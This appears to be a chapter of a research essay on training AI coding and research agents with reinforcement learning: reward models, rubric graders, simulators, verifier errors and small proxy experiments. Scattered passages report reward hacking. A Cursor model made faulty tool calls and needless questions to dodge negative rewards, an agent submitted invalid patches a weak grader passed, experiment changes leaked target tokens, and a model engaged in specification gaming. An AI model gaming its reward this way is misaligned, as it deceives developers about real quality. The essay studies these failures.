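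The C compiler example suggests that long projects can generally be handled by dividing them into short tasks and training on those. This requires that each part have its own check and that parts which pass their checks be very likely to work together. Linux met the first condition because its developers had already divided the kernel into files, and established rules determine how compiled files fit together. It nearly met the second, except that some pairs of files failed only in combination.

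Useful feedback may be harder to get on new projects. Twenty components form 190 pairs, and tests of individual components don't check how any pair interacts. Tests of the complete program can reveal problems between components, but they take longer and give less information about the cause. The agent also has to choose the components. As with the program that searches code, a program with poorly chosen components may pass every test until the requirements change.

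*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether passing current tests predicts how easily an agent can change the code later, using sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The task and its hidden tests were the same both times.

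Agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. The gap grew to 14 points (19.6% versus 33.6%) when the tests from earlier changes also had to pass. In one project, an agent's first change used a faulty method to split input into lines. The agent reused the method in the next task and failed, although it had solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

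Most of the damage came from existing failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code failed an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Where the earlier tests passed and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'. They did 2.7 points better with their own, with an uncertainty range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

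This is encouraging for decomposition. If code that passes its tests is also a sound basis for the next change, developers can train on separate changes and include the earlier tests in each reward. But the study covers only three consecutive changes, and half of the human changes altered 17 lines or fewer. The agents also worked within designs that people had created. A few small edits to a well-organised program may do little harm even if each is slightly clumsy.

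Orlanski and colleagues found more deterioration when agents designed the program themselves. They measured the share of a program's complexity that was in already complicated functions. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects, and it rose about five times as fast in the agents' programs. In one project, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one shared function.

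The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a project, while the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Worse code may have contributed, but later stages could also have been harder. Pan and colleagues found no link between the usual signs of poor code and failure on the next task. Instructions to avoid repetitive and overcomplicated code produced cleaner programs from the start, but they didn't generally stop the later decline, and they slightly lowered the share of stages that passed every test.

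Neither study covers a project with hundreds of changes, where small design faults have much longer to accumulate. Orlanski and colleagues cite *EvoClaw*, in which agents build on their own code across 98 milestones. It reports that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. In *SWE-CI* (2026), mistakes also carry over from one round to the next. After each round, it compares the agent's code with a finished version of the project and bases the next request on what is still missing.

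Such sequences could also serve as training tasks. A developer could reward a first design according to how well the agent handles the next seven requests. The agent can make the later changes immediately, so feedback on maintainability may come much faster than it does for a human team. GPT-5.5 took an average of six minutes and $1.51 per stage in *SlopCodeBench*, so eight stages would take about 48 minutes and cost $12. The value of this feedback depends on whether the invented requests resemble those of real customers, and the training method must still trace the final score back to a design choice made at the start.

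Users' reactions are harder to generate on demand, but they aren't always slow. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its coding model, converts the users' responses into rewards and produces an updated model every five hours. A daily.dev summary of Cursor's account reports that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat by making faulty tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

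Cursor gets feedback quickly because it has many users and asks them about small pieces of work. A user may reject a bad edit within a minute but might need months to discover that a new accounting program doesn't suit the business. By then, the company can restore the program's code from a snapshot, but it can't undo its customers' experience with the program.

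## Grading work with a model instead of a test

If customers need months to find out whether a new accounting program suits their business, a developer could train a model, called a reward model, to predict their verdict and use the prediction as the agent's reward. A reward model gives a score as soon as the agent finishes, it can judge work that has no tests, and many copies can run at once. But it has to learn from real examples what good work looks like, and any errors in its scores will affect what the agent learns.

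### Predicting test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model for bug repairs. It reads the whole record of an attempt, including every command and its output, followed by the final patch. It then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The score depends on the probability it gives each answer:

score = probability of YES ÷ (probability of YES + probability of NO)

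For example, probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give a score of 0.75. Only 12.5% of attempts fitted within a limit of 32,000 tokens, so the researchers raised it to 256,000.

The reward model was trained to predict whether a coding attempt would pass its task's tests. Its training data came from more than 400,000 attempts by three coding models, of which about 100,000 were usable. Each attempt was labeled by running the tests. Tasks that no attempt had solved were dropped, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair.

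The reward model therefore learned from the same kind of tests it is meant to improve on. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied collection of tests to give it a less noisy measure of correctness than individual tests provide. This is plausible for faults peculiar to one project's tests, such as pylint's tests requiring a particular function name. But if tests in every project ignore clumsy code, training on them gives the reward model no signal to penalize it.

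In RL, the researchers added the reward model's score to the test result. An attempt earned 1 + score if it passed the tests, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if it never finished. A failed attempt could therefore never earn more than one that passed.

The reward model's score matters most when every attempt in a group fails, because the tests alone then provide no signal. Suppose the model gives one of eight failed attempts 0.6 and the others 0.1. GRPO then gives the higher-scoring attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.11 and 0.10 would produce the same advantages, so a meaningless difference between failed attempts can affect the update as much as a real one.

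On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. Training with the reward model alone brought faster progress at first but weaker results later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
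|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, so some of it may be luck. But the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. SWE-RM alone did about as well there as the tests alone, which suggests that a model can replace the final test run if it has learned from enough earlier test runs.

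The last row of the table shows what happens with a worse reward model, trained on only 5,000 attempts. It was still about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier pair of reward models. Both improved results by just over 4.5 percentage points when choosing among finished attempts, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

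Choosing the best attempt only requires the top score to be right, whereas RL uses all the scores. The better of the two reward models was more likely to rank a successful attempt above a failed one. It was also better calibrated, meaning about 70% of the attempts it scored at 0.7 had succeeded. Even SWE-RM ranks the failed attempt higher in more than a fifth of pairs containing one success and one failure.

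SWE-RM saves little time on bug repairs, because the tests usually take seconds and the agent still needs a working sandbox during the attempt. Its benefit is that it gives a finer score than the tests do. A reward model would save much more time on work whose results take weeks to appear, but developers would have to wait weeks for each training example.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria, and a model marks the work against each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the work meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary pass/fail test is a rubric with a single criterion. Grading with a rubric doesn't require labelled attempts, because the grader's general training already lets it apply the criteria.

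In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a repository before writing the rubric, so that the criteria would fit the code. A second model then graded patches against the rubric without running any code. For the SymPy bug, such a rubric might give a weight of 3 to returning 0 when a is divisible by p, and a weight of 1 to leaving unrelated files alone.

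The researchers used the rubrics to choose one of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The chosen patches solved 54.2% of tasks, compared with 50.2% for the best alternative grader and 39.6% for a random choice. Choosing with the real tests would have solved 65.6%. This is promising, but SWE-RM shows that a grader that chooses patches well can still give poor rewards for training.

Rubrics can also catch problems that tests miss. When a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's criticisms as useful, such as a missed root cause or an unusual case the patch didn't handle. The other 46% were mostly unhelpful, often because the rubric required one particular solution, as unfair tests also do.

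### Simulating the environment

A reward model replaces only the final score, while a learned simulator also replaces the environment by predicting what it would return after each action. This could help with websites that would block agents from practising on them.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which a language model learns from recorded sessions to predict the next page as text. The model also decides whether the agent has completed the task. An agent trained by RL only on these predictions completed 63.9% of tasks in WebShop, a test built around an online shop, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained on 80,000 steps in WebShop itself. After the first agent practised on 5,000 steps in WebShop, its success rate rose to 75.0%. This simulated practice therefore greatly reduced the need for real practice,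 although the language model had learned from recordings of real practice.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) applied the idea to bug repairs. A sandbox carries out file searches and edits, which need few resources, and one model predicts what the agent's programs would print. A second model writes a simulated test report and decides whether the patch passes. Both models are given the correct fix, but the agent isn't. Training a model to imitate successful attempts from this simulated environment raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and RL then raised it to 55.0%.

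The simulated feedback was noticeably worse than real feedback. The largest version of the test model agreed with real tests 77% of the time. When the researchers gave an existing agent predicted output instead of real output, its success rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2%. They also tried RL with a less accurate test model, which predicted pass or fail without reasoning first. After about 20 updates, the agent began to submit short, invalid patches that the model wrongly passed.

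SWE-World mainly saves the work of installing old software, which often fails. It may not save time once the software is installed, since running a few tests can be as quick as having a large model predict their results. A model would need recordings of a slow process to simulate it, and these take longer to collect than recordings of a fast one.

### When checking is easier than doing

All these methods assume that judging work, or predicting its result, is easier than doing it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. A new diet is harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people would take years.

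Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He looks for five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. A trained grader can check quickly, run as many copies at once, and score solutions on a scale. It can't make people agree on what a good solution is, and its scores can track quality only if the finished work contains enough evidence of that quality.

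Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of tests for a program. Similarly, developers can pay once for labelled attempts to train a reward model, which then scores new attempts cheaply. But a model could not judge the bison diet from its description, however much it was trained, unless earlier studies had shown how similar diets affect people.

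Software projects fall between these extremes. An experienced programmer can often see that a patch misses a case, even if finding the bug took hours. It is harder to tell from the code whether a design will suit requests made two years later. A grader could learn to recognise designs that usually cause trouble, but only from projects old enough for that trouble to have appeared.

### A rising score and falling quality

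Even a grader that is right most of the time can make a model worse, because training favours whatever earns a high score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a grader that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. For such a grader,

share of correct answers = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong).

Suppose a grading model accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. At first it accepts half of the answers, and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After more training, it accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 40%. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It can get worse as training continues, because the more often the trained model produces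 wrong answers that earn a reward, the more strongly training reinforces them.

Some grading errors are fairly harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same amount to every score but still ranks the answers perfectly. Random errors also do little harm, since they push the model in different directions and largely cancel out over many attempts. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that kind of answer.

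This may explain why studies disagree about how much grading errors harm training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one study in which errors in up to 20% of scores changed the final result by less than a percentage point. In another, systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or made it collapse. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to train on.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted. Two cases can have the same grader and identical rewards even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training then proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so any alarm based on that record would go off equally often in both cases.

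Developers usually know more than the record contains. The short patches in the SWE-World experiment looked suspicious because people know roughly what a real repair involves. A wrong answer that looks like a good one won't raise suspicion, so somebody has to check some accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues used the results of such checks to correct each update. When they did this with a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, correctness rose again.

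### Over-optimisation in practice

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a model that answered medical and scientific questions. One grader, GPT-4o-mini, was fairly weak, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, was much more accurate. Three stronger models checked the grading but played no part in training. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

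With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. The grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or counted a claim that the answer never made. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

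A better grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the three strong models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

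The judges were also models and may share some of the graders' blind spots. The trained models were small, and the researchers ran each main experiment only once. But *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar decline in law. A model trained on legal questions earned steadily higher rewards while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between updates 15 and 45. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon. By the end of training, it had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and improved on only four.

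Much less is known about this problem in robotics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot controllers, finds little research on how long a controller can train against a learned grader before its score stops reflecting success. A model that judges videos of a robot folding shirts could have the same weakness as one that judges legal answers.

### Returning to real outcomes

One remedy is to retrain the grader on the model's latest work. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on short stories and on plans for AI safety experiments. A strong model stood in for a human expert whose reviews are expensive, and a weaker one did the everyday grading. When the weaker grader stayed fixed, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred training updates. The best version of the trained model before the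 decline had achieved only 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on plans.

When the researchers regularly retrained the grader on new expert reviews, the model achieved the full improvement on both tasks. This took about a third as many reviews for stories, and a tenth as many for plans, as having the expert score every attempt. A story grader retrained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the written reviews, failed within 200 updates each time.

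This is a large reduction, but it still leaves thousands of reviews. At half an hour each, 10,000 reviews would take human experts 5,000 hours. Human experts may also be less consistent than the model used in their place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round tends to bring a smaller gain.

Developers can also keep real tests in the reward, as Shum and colleagues did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a similar result outside coding, in which training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone. Cui and colleagues avoid model graders altogether, because a model's estimate of progress may not reflect any real change in what the program can do. They run tests throughout an attempt instead, which is safer when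 tests exist and finish quickly.

When they don't, a grader trained on a limited number of real results can score many more episodes. SWE-RM needed about 100,000 labelled attempts, though an earlier version that learned from 20,000 supported stable training. If each attempt took twelve hours, collecting 20,000 would require 240,000 hours of machine time, or one day with 10,000 sandboxes running in parallel. This would be expensive, but a large developer could do it. The grader could then score millions of attempts.

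The accounting program is a harder case because its real result takes months to appear and depends on customers, whom nobody can copy. Records of older programs could supply the grader's first examples. But as the agent improves, it will produce programs unlike those in the records, and the grader's mistakes about them will start to matter. To correct these mistakes, the developer would have to give some of the new programs to customers and wait several more months for each round of retraining.

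## Running machine learning experiments

In a machine learning experiment, an agent writes a program that trains a model, a computer runs the program, and the model's accuracy on unseen data supplies the reward without any input from customers. But the agent has to wait for the training to finish. Runs averaged nearly 200 seconds in the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, and reproducing a paper in *KLong* could take more than 12 hours. The wait slows the agent's learning and can change what it learns, because results from quick programs reach the system training it sooner.

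### Why quick programs win

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) applied RL to 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote complete programs, a sandbox ran them, and a grader scored their predictions.

One task was to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. As training went on, the average running time of the agent's programs fell drastically. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, took longer and scored 0.65.

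The researchers blame asynchronous training, because each worker returns its result as soon as it is ready. They estimate the number of results each worker returns from one kind of program as

results = probability of choosing that kind × time available ÷ running time.

Suppose 50 workers run logistic regression at one second a run, and 50 others run gradient boosting at 100 seconds a run. In 1,000 seconds, the first group returns 50,000 results and the second returns 500. Even if each gradient boosting run has an advantage of 1 and each logistic regression run only 0.1, logistic regression contributes 5,000 to the update and gradient boosting contributes 500.

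To correct this, the researchers multiply each result's contribution by the program's running time. The totals become 5,000 for logistic regression and 50,000 for gradient boosting, so the better method has ten times the influence. The researchers also divide by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large.

The formula overstates the problem in some systems. If each worker chose a new program after every run and always finished it, the two methods would return results equally often in the long run, and weighting by duration would favour slow programs. But quick results would still arrive first and could change the model before any slow ones came back. Slow programs are also more likely to hit a time limit and return nothing.

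The correction helped modestly. In one comparison, the agent moved from logistic regression to gradient boosting and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Across the tasks, the best programs improved by an average of 3.85%. Running times still fell during training, partly because many of the best programs were fast. Tian and Yang's method instead favors faster programs by subtracting a penalty for time from the reward. It suits a developer who wants the most improvement per hour, while duration weighting suits one who wants the best final program.

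Giving partial credit helped much more, with an average improvement of 22%. A program that failed completely earned −10. A separate, unchanging copy of the language model added print statements to each program, such as one reporting that the data had loaded, and each statement that ran added 0.1. A working program received its real score instead, usually between −1 and 1. An agent that learned to trigger all seven statements without solving the task would therefore gain only 0.7, far less than by making the program work.

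After one to three days of training on each task, the small model beat all the larger models in the comparison on 8 of the 12 tasks. Its results were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used a program that stored and refined its earlier attempts. Giving another large model, GPT-4o, 100 hours instead of 24 barely improved its results, so practice that changed the weights helped more than extra time.

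However, the comparison favoured the small model. The researchers chose tasks on which it could already produce valid entries, and trained it separately for each competition, using the same grader that produced the final scores. The experiment shows that RL can find a good program for one dataset, but it doesn't test whether the agent became better at machine learning in general.

### Experiments as the reward for ideas

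In a Kaggle task, the prediction target and the data are already given. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models more freedom by using experiments to score research ideas. One model describes an idea in words, and a coding model writes ten versions of the code changes the idea requires. If a version doesn't fit the existing program, the coding model can revise it up to twice. The system takes the first version that fits, runs the experiment and returns a score.

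The researchers chose two problems from AI development. The first was to find ideas that improve GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, for teaching a small model mathematics. The second came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Each training run in the second problem lasted 25 minutes on eight chips, and the reward was 1 divided by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

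Even this simple measurement was open to reward hacking. Several times during development, a proposed change let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers prevented this by rewriting the final test so that the model predicted one token at a time.

Their first method searched for ideas in rounds without changing the models' weights. After the first round, half of the new ideas combined earlier successes and half had to differ from earlier ideas. Later rounds focused more on the successes. The table shows the best results after ten rounds.

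| Problem | Starting point | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem. The speedrun record came from a public contest and shows how much the search had missed. The Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

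The search was practical because the experiments were short. Ten rounds of 80 speedrun ideas require 800 runs, or about 2,700 chip-hours. On 640 chips, all 80 runs in a round could happen at once, so the ten rounds would need just over four hours of training time, compared with two weeks on a single group of eight chips.

The researchers then tried RL, using the experiments' results to update a model that proposed ideas. Its ideas improved on average on both problems. In mathematics, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, with a score of 0 for ideas that failed to run. But the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement, which is a serious weakness for research because one excellent idea can be worth more than many safe ones.

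The model had narrowed its range of ideas. In the speedrun, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round involved one of two simple changes: replacing a method of keeping numbers inside the network within a suitable range, or averaging saved versions of the network's weights. By the end of training, 119 of the 128 did. The model also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas that the coding model couldn't implement.

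The speedrun's reward made this outcome likely. The starting program had a loss of 3.255 and a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the search had a loss of about 3.141 and a reward of 0.318. A failed experiment got a reward of 0. Compared with the starting program, a failure therefore lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the best idea raised it, so a model could raise its average far more by avoiding failures than by finding better ideas. A reward that counted only improvements over the starting program would reduce this imbalance.

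It probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. The best mathematics ideas also failed to improve, even though the rewards for success there were much more widely spread. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear gain early in training and stopped. Pu and colleagues had kept behaviour varied in ordinary tasks by limiting how far the model moved from its original behaviour, so a more careful setup might do better here too.

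Longer experiments also make it harder to get enough practice. The speedrun training took 68 rounds of 128 ideas each, or 8,704 experiments. With 1,024 chips, a round could finish in 25 minutes and all 68 in about 28 hours. If each experiment took 12 hours, the same training would need 34 days and almost 30 times as much computing.

### What short experiments make possible

Newer models do better on such contests. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a constrained version of the speedrun, among other tasks. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's strong result on that test.

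*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments to an existing solution, cutting its training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75 in every run. Claude Fable went further and introduced new ideas. "Specification gaming" in the title is another name for reward hacking, so the best-performing model also needed monitoring.

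The post's scores come from running each solution 200 times. Repetition matters because training involves chance, for example in the model's initial weights and the order of its data. Suppose 100 ideas have no effect, but chance shifts each measurement by about 1%. If researchers test every idea once, the best will appear to help by about 2.5%. With 200 runs of each idea, the apparent gain falls to less than 0.2%. A developer can run a solution 200 times when training takes seconds, but can rarely repeat an experiment that takes a week.

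Short experiments also make it possible to measure how much AI helps human researchers. In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular purpose. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

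Random assignment prevents more skilled researchers from choosing the newer model and making it look better. But the pilot covers only one task, which has an unusually clear score. It also compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it.

The 1.8 speed-up also excludes time spent waiting for training runs. If a project needed eight hours of active work and eight hours of training runs, cutting the work to 4.4 hours would shorten the project from 16 hours to 12.4, a speed-up of only 1.3. A better model might also need fewer runs, and in this task a faster script shortens every later test. Where neither is true, speeding up the active work makes waiting a larger share of the project.

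### Small runs as simulators

Researchers can cut the waiting time by running a proxy experiment, a small test they use to predict the result of a large one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the practice ubiquitous in language model development. A team might train several small models on different mixtures of web pages, books and code, then use the best mixture for a much larger model.

The predictions often rely on scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model improves with more computing, parameters or data. A common form is

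loss = floor + a × computing^(−b),

where the floor is the loss that remains however much computing the developer uses, and researchers estimate a and b from small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used a floor of 1.9 and found that b was about 0.093 for a modern design.

Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor of 1.9. Using 1,000 times as much computing divides that 2.0 by 1,000^0.093, or about 1.9, which leaves about 1.05. The predicted loss is therefore 1.9 + 1.05 = 2.95.

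Such predictions can be accurate. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. But small errors in b matter when extrapolating that far. In the example, a b of 0.103 would give a loss of 2.88 instead of 2.95, a difference equivalent to about doubling the computing.

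Proxies are especially useful for choosing settings. Suppose a company wants to compare 20 learning rates, which control how much each update changes the weights. Its final model will have 10 billion parameters. One training run will occupy its computers for 30 days, so testing all 20 rates at full size would take 600 days.

The computing a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and a common rule is to increase parameters and data at the same rate. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore needs a tenth of the data and a hundredth of the computing. Twenty such runs would take six days on the same computers. With the final run, the company would finish in 36 days instead of 600. Models with 100 million parameters would cut the 20 tests to about an hour and a half, but the company would have to extrapolate across a much larger gap in size.

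The best learning rate usually changes with a model's size, so a rate tuned on a small model may not work on a large one. Maximal update parametrization (µP) adjusts the starting weights and learning rates of different layers according to their width. The aim is for each update to have a similar effect at both sizes, so that a setting that works well in the small model also works well in the large one. With a common training algorithm, making the internal layers 16 times as wide means dividing their learning rate by 16, so a rate of 0.01 becomes 0.000625. *Signal and Noise* includes µP among the methods that depend on small experiments, and cautions that results from such experiments aren't always reliable.

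### When small results mislead

A small experiment can make a good idea look less useful than it is. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements by how many times less computing the new method needed to match the old one. They compared transformers, the design used in today's language models, with LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text in order and carries a limited memory forward.

| Level of the comparison | Computing an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
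|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor) | 29 times |
| Typical computing in 2017 | about 77 times |
| Typical computing in 2023 | 352 times, for an early transformer |

The last two figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small changes in the estimated trend for LSTMs would alter the 352 considerably. Even so, the measured advantage grew severalfold within the range the researchers tested.

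By contrast, most of the other changes they tested each reduced the necessary computing by less than a factor of two. These included newer ways of representing word order and of keeping numbers inside the model within a suitable range. Together, the changes gave about the same advantage at every size, so a small run is a good guide to improvements like these.

Researchers can't easily tell in advance whether a method's benefit will grow with the amount of computing used. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed in a small test by a factor of 1.2, and this factor grows by half with every tenfold increase in computing. After five such increases, the factor is about 9. A method that started at 0.8, and so looked harmful, would reach about 6 at the same rate of growth. A company that dropped every idea without an early benefit would never discover that the second method works at scale.

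Gains can also shrink when developers combine changes. The changes Gundlach and colleagues tested would give a 21.7-fold gain if their separate benefits multiplied, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so the second has less left to improve. An agent credited in full for each separate experiment would overestimate the combined benefit of its ideas.

Advice on how to scale models has also suffered from this problem. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide extra computing between parameters and data, and they favoured parameters too heavily. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues point to later work that traced the mistake partly to the small models and to parameters the OpenAI team had left out of its count.

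The two recommendations worked about equally well at the model sizes the OpenAI team had tested, but their results diverged in larger models. By 2023, a developer following the older advice would have needed about 3.7 times as much computing to get the same result, though it isn't clear how many developers followed it. Repeating the experiments more times at the original sizes would have made the measurements more precise, but it wouldn't have shown how much the difference would matter later.

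Rankings can even reverse over a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how often developers should repeat a limited set of training text. For a model with 35 million parameters trained on text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24. For one with 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower, which means the model trained with 36 repetitions gave the correct next token about 13% less probability on average. The larger model can memorise more of the text, which may explain why additional repetitions harmed it sooner.

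Some of these errors come from how researchers run the proxy. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare the rankings of training datasets in small and large models. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much lower learning rates raised it above 0.92 for all three small models tested. A low rate trains a model more slowly, so the best learning rate for training a small model can differ from the best one for using it as a proxy.

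The right measurement can also depend on the size of the model. On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, so they all score about 25% on four-choice questions, whatever data they were trained on. Testing a model with a billion parameters may therefore give no information about which dataset would make a larger one better at difficult reasoning.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a separate measure in the small model that rises and falls with the large model's test score. In one case, the small model has 1 billion parameters and the large one has 32 billion. A developer could use such a measure to compare datasets, or to decide whether extending training from 3 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion is worth the money.

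### Compared with a robot simulator

Small training runs are a faster substitute for large ones, as simulators are for real robots, but the errors in both can mislead a learner. If an agent tries thousands of ideas and keeps the one with the best small-scale result, it will tend to select ideas whose benefits disappear at larger scale, much as a simulated arm learns grasps that depend on unrealistic friction. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas still worked in larger models or on other data, so some of the gains may not hold up there.

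A small training run is a real experiment because it uses the same kinds of program, data and chips as a large one, whereas a robot simulator only approximates real physics. The small run differs from the final one mainly in size, and researchers can measure the effect of size in steps. A team might test an idea with 100 million parameters, then 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion, and drop it if the benefit shrinks each time. Robotics has no similarly gradual steps from a simulated object, such as a toy octopus, to the physical one.

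Developers could also improve the reward for research agents by testing each idea on models of several sizes and giving more weight to gains that hold steady or grow as the models get larger. In robotics, OpenAI varied its simulated hand so widely that the controller had to work under many conditions. Testing ideas on several model sizes and datasets would similarly discourage an agent from exploiting the peculiarities of one small model.

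However, the computing required rises quickly with model size. If parameters and data grow together, a model three times as large needs nine times as much computing. The four tests above would use 1, 9, 100 and 900 units, so the largest would account for about 90% of the total. A developer can avoid most of this computing by running the largest test only on the few ideas that do well in the smaller ones, but would then miss ideas that help only at larger sizes.

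*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that small runs alone can't establish that a result will hold at a larger scale. Researchers therefore have to check each proxy with occasional expensive larger runs, just as they have to check a robot simulator against some attempts on a real robot.

### The largest training runs

The hardest training runs to learn from are the largest ones, which produce a company's leading models. Suppose such a run uses 50,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour, for a total of $216 million. If the company treated each run as one RL episode, a group of eight attempts would cost over $1.7 billion and take about two years if run one after another. A robot arm making 104 grasps an hour makes eight attempts in under five minutes.

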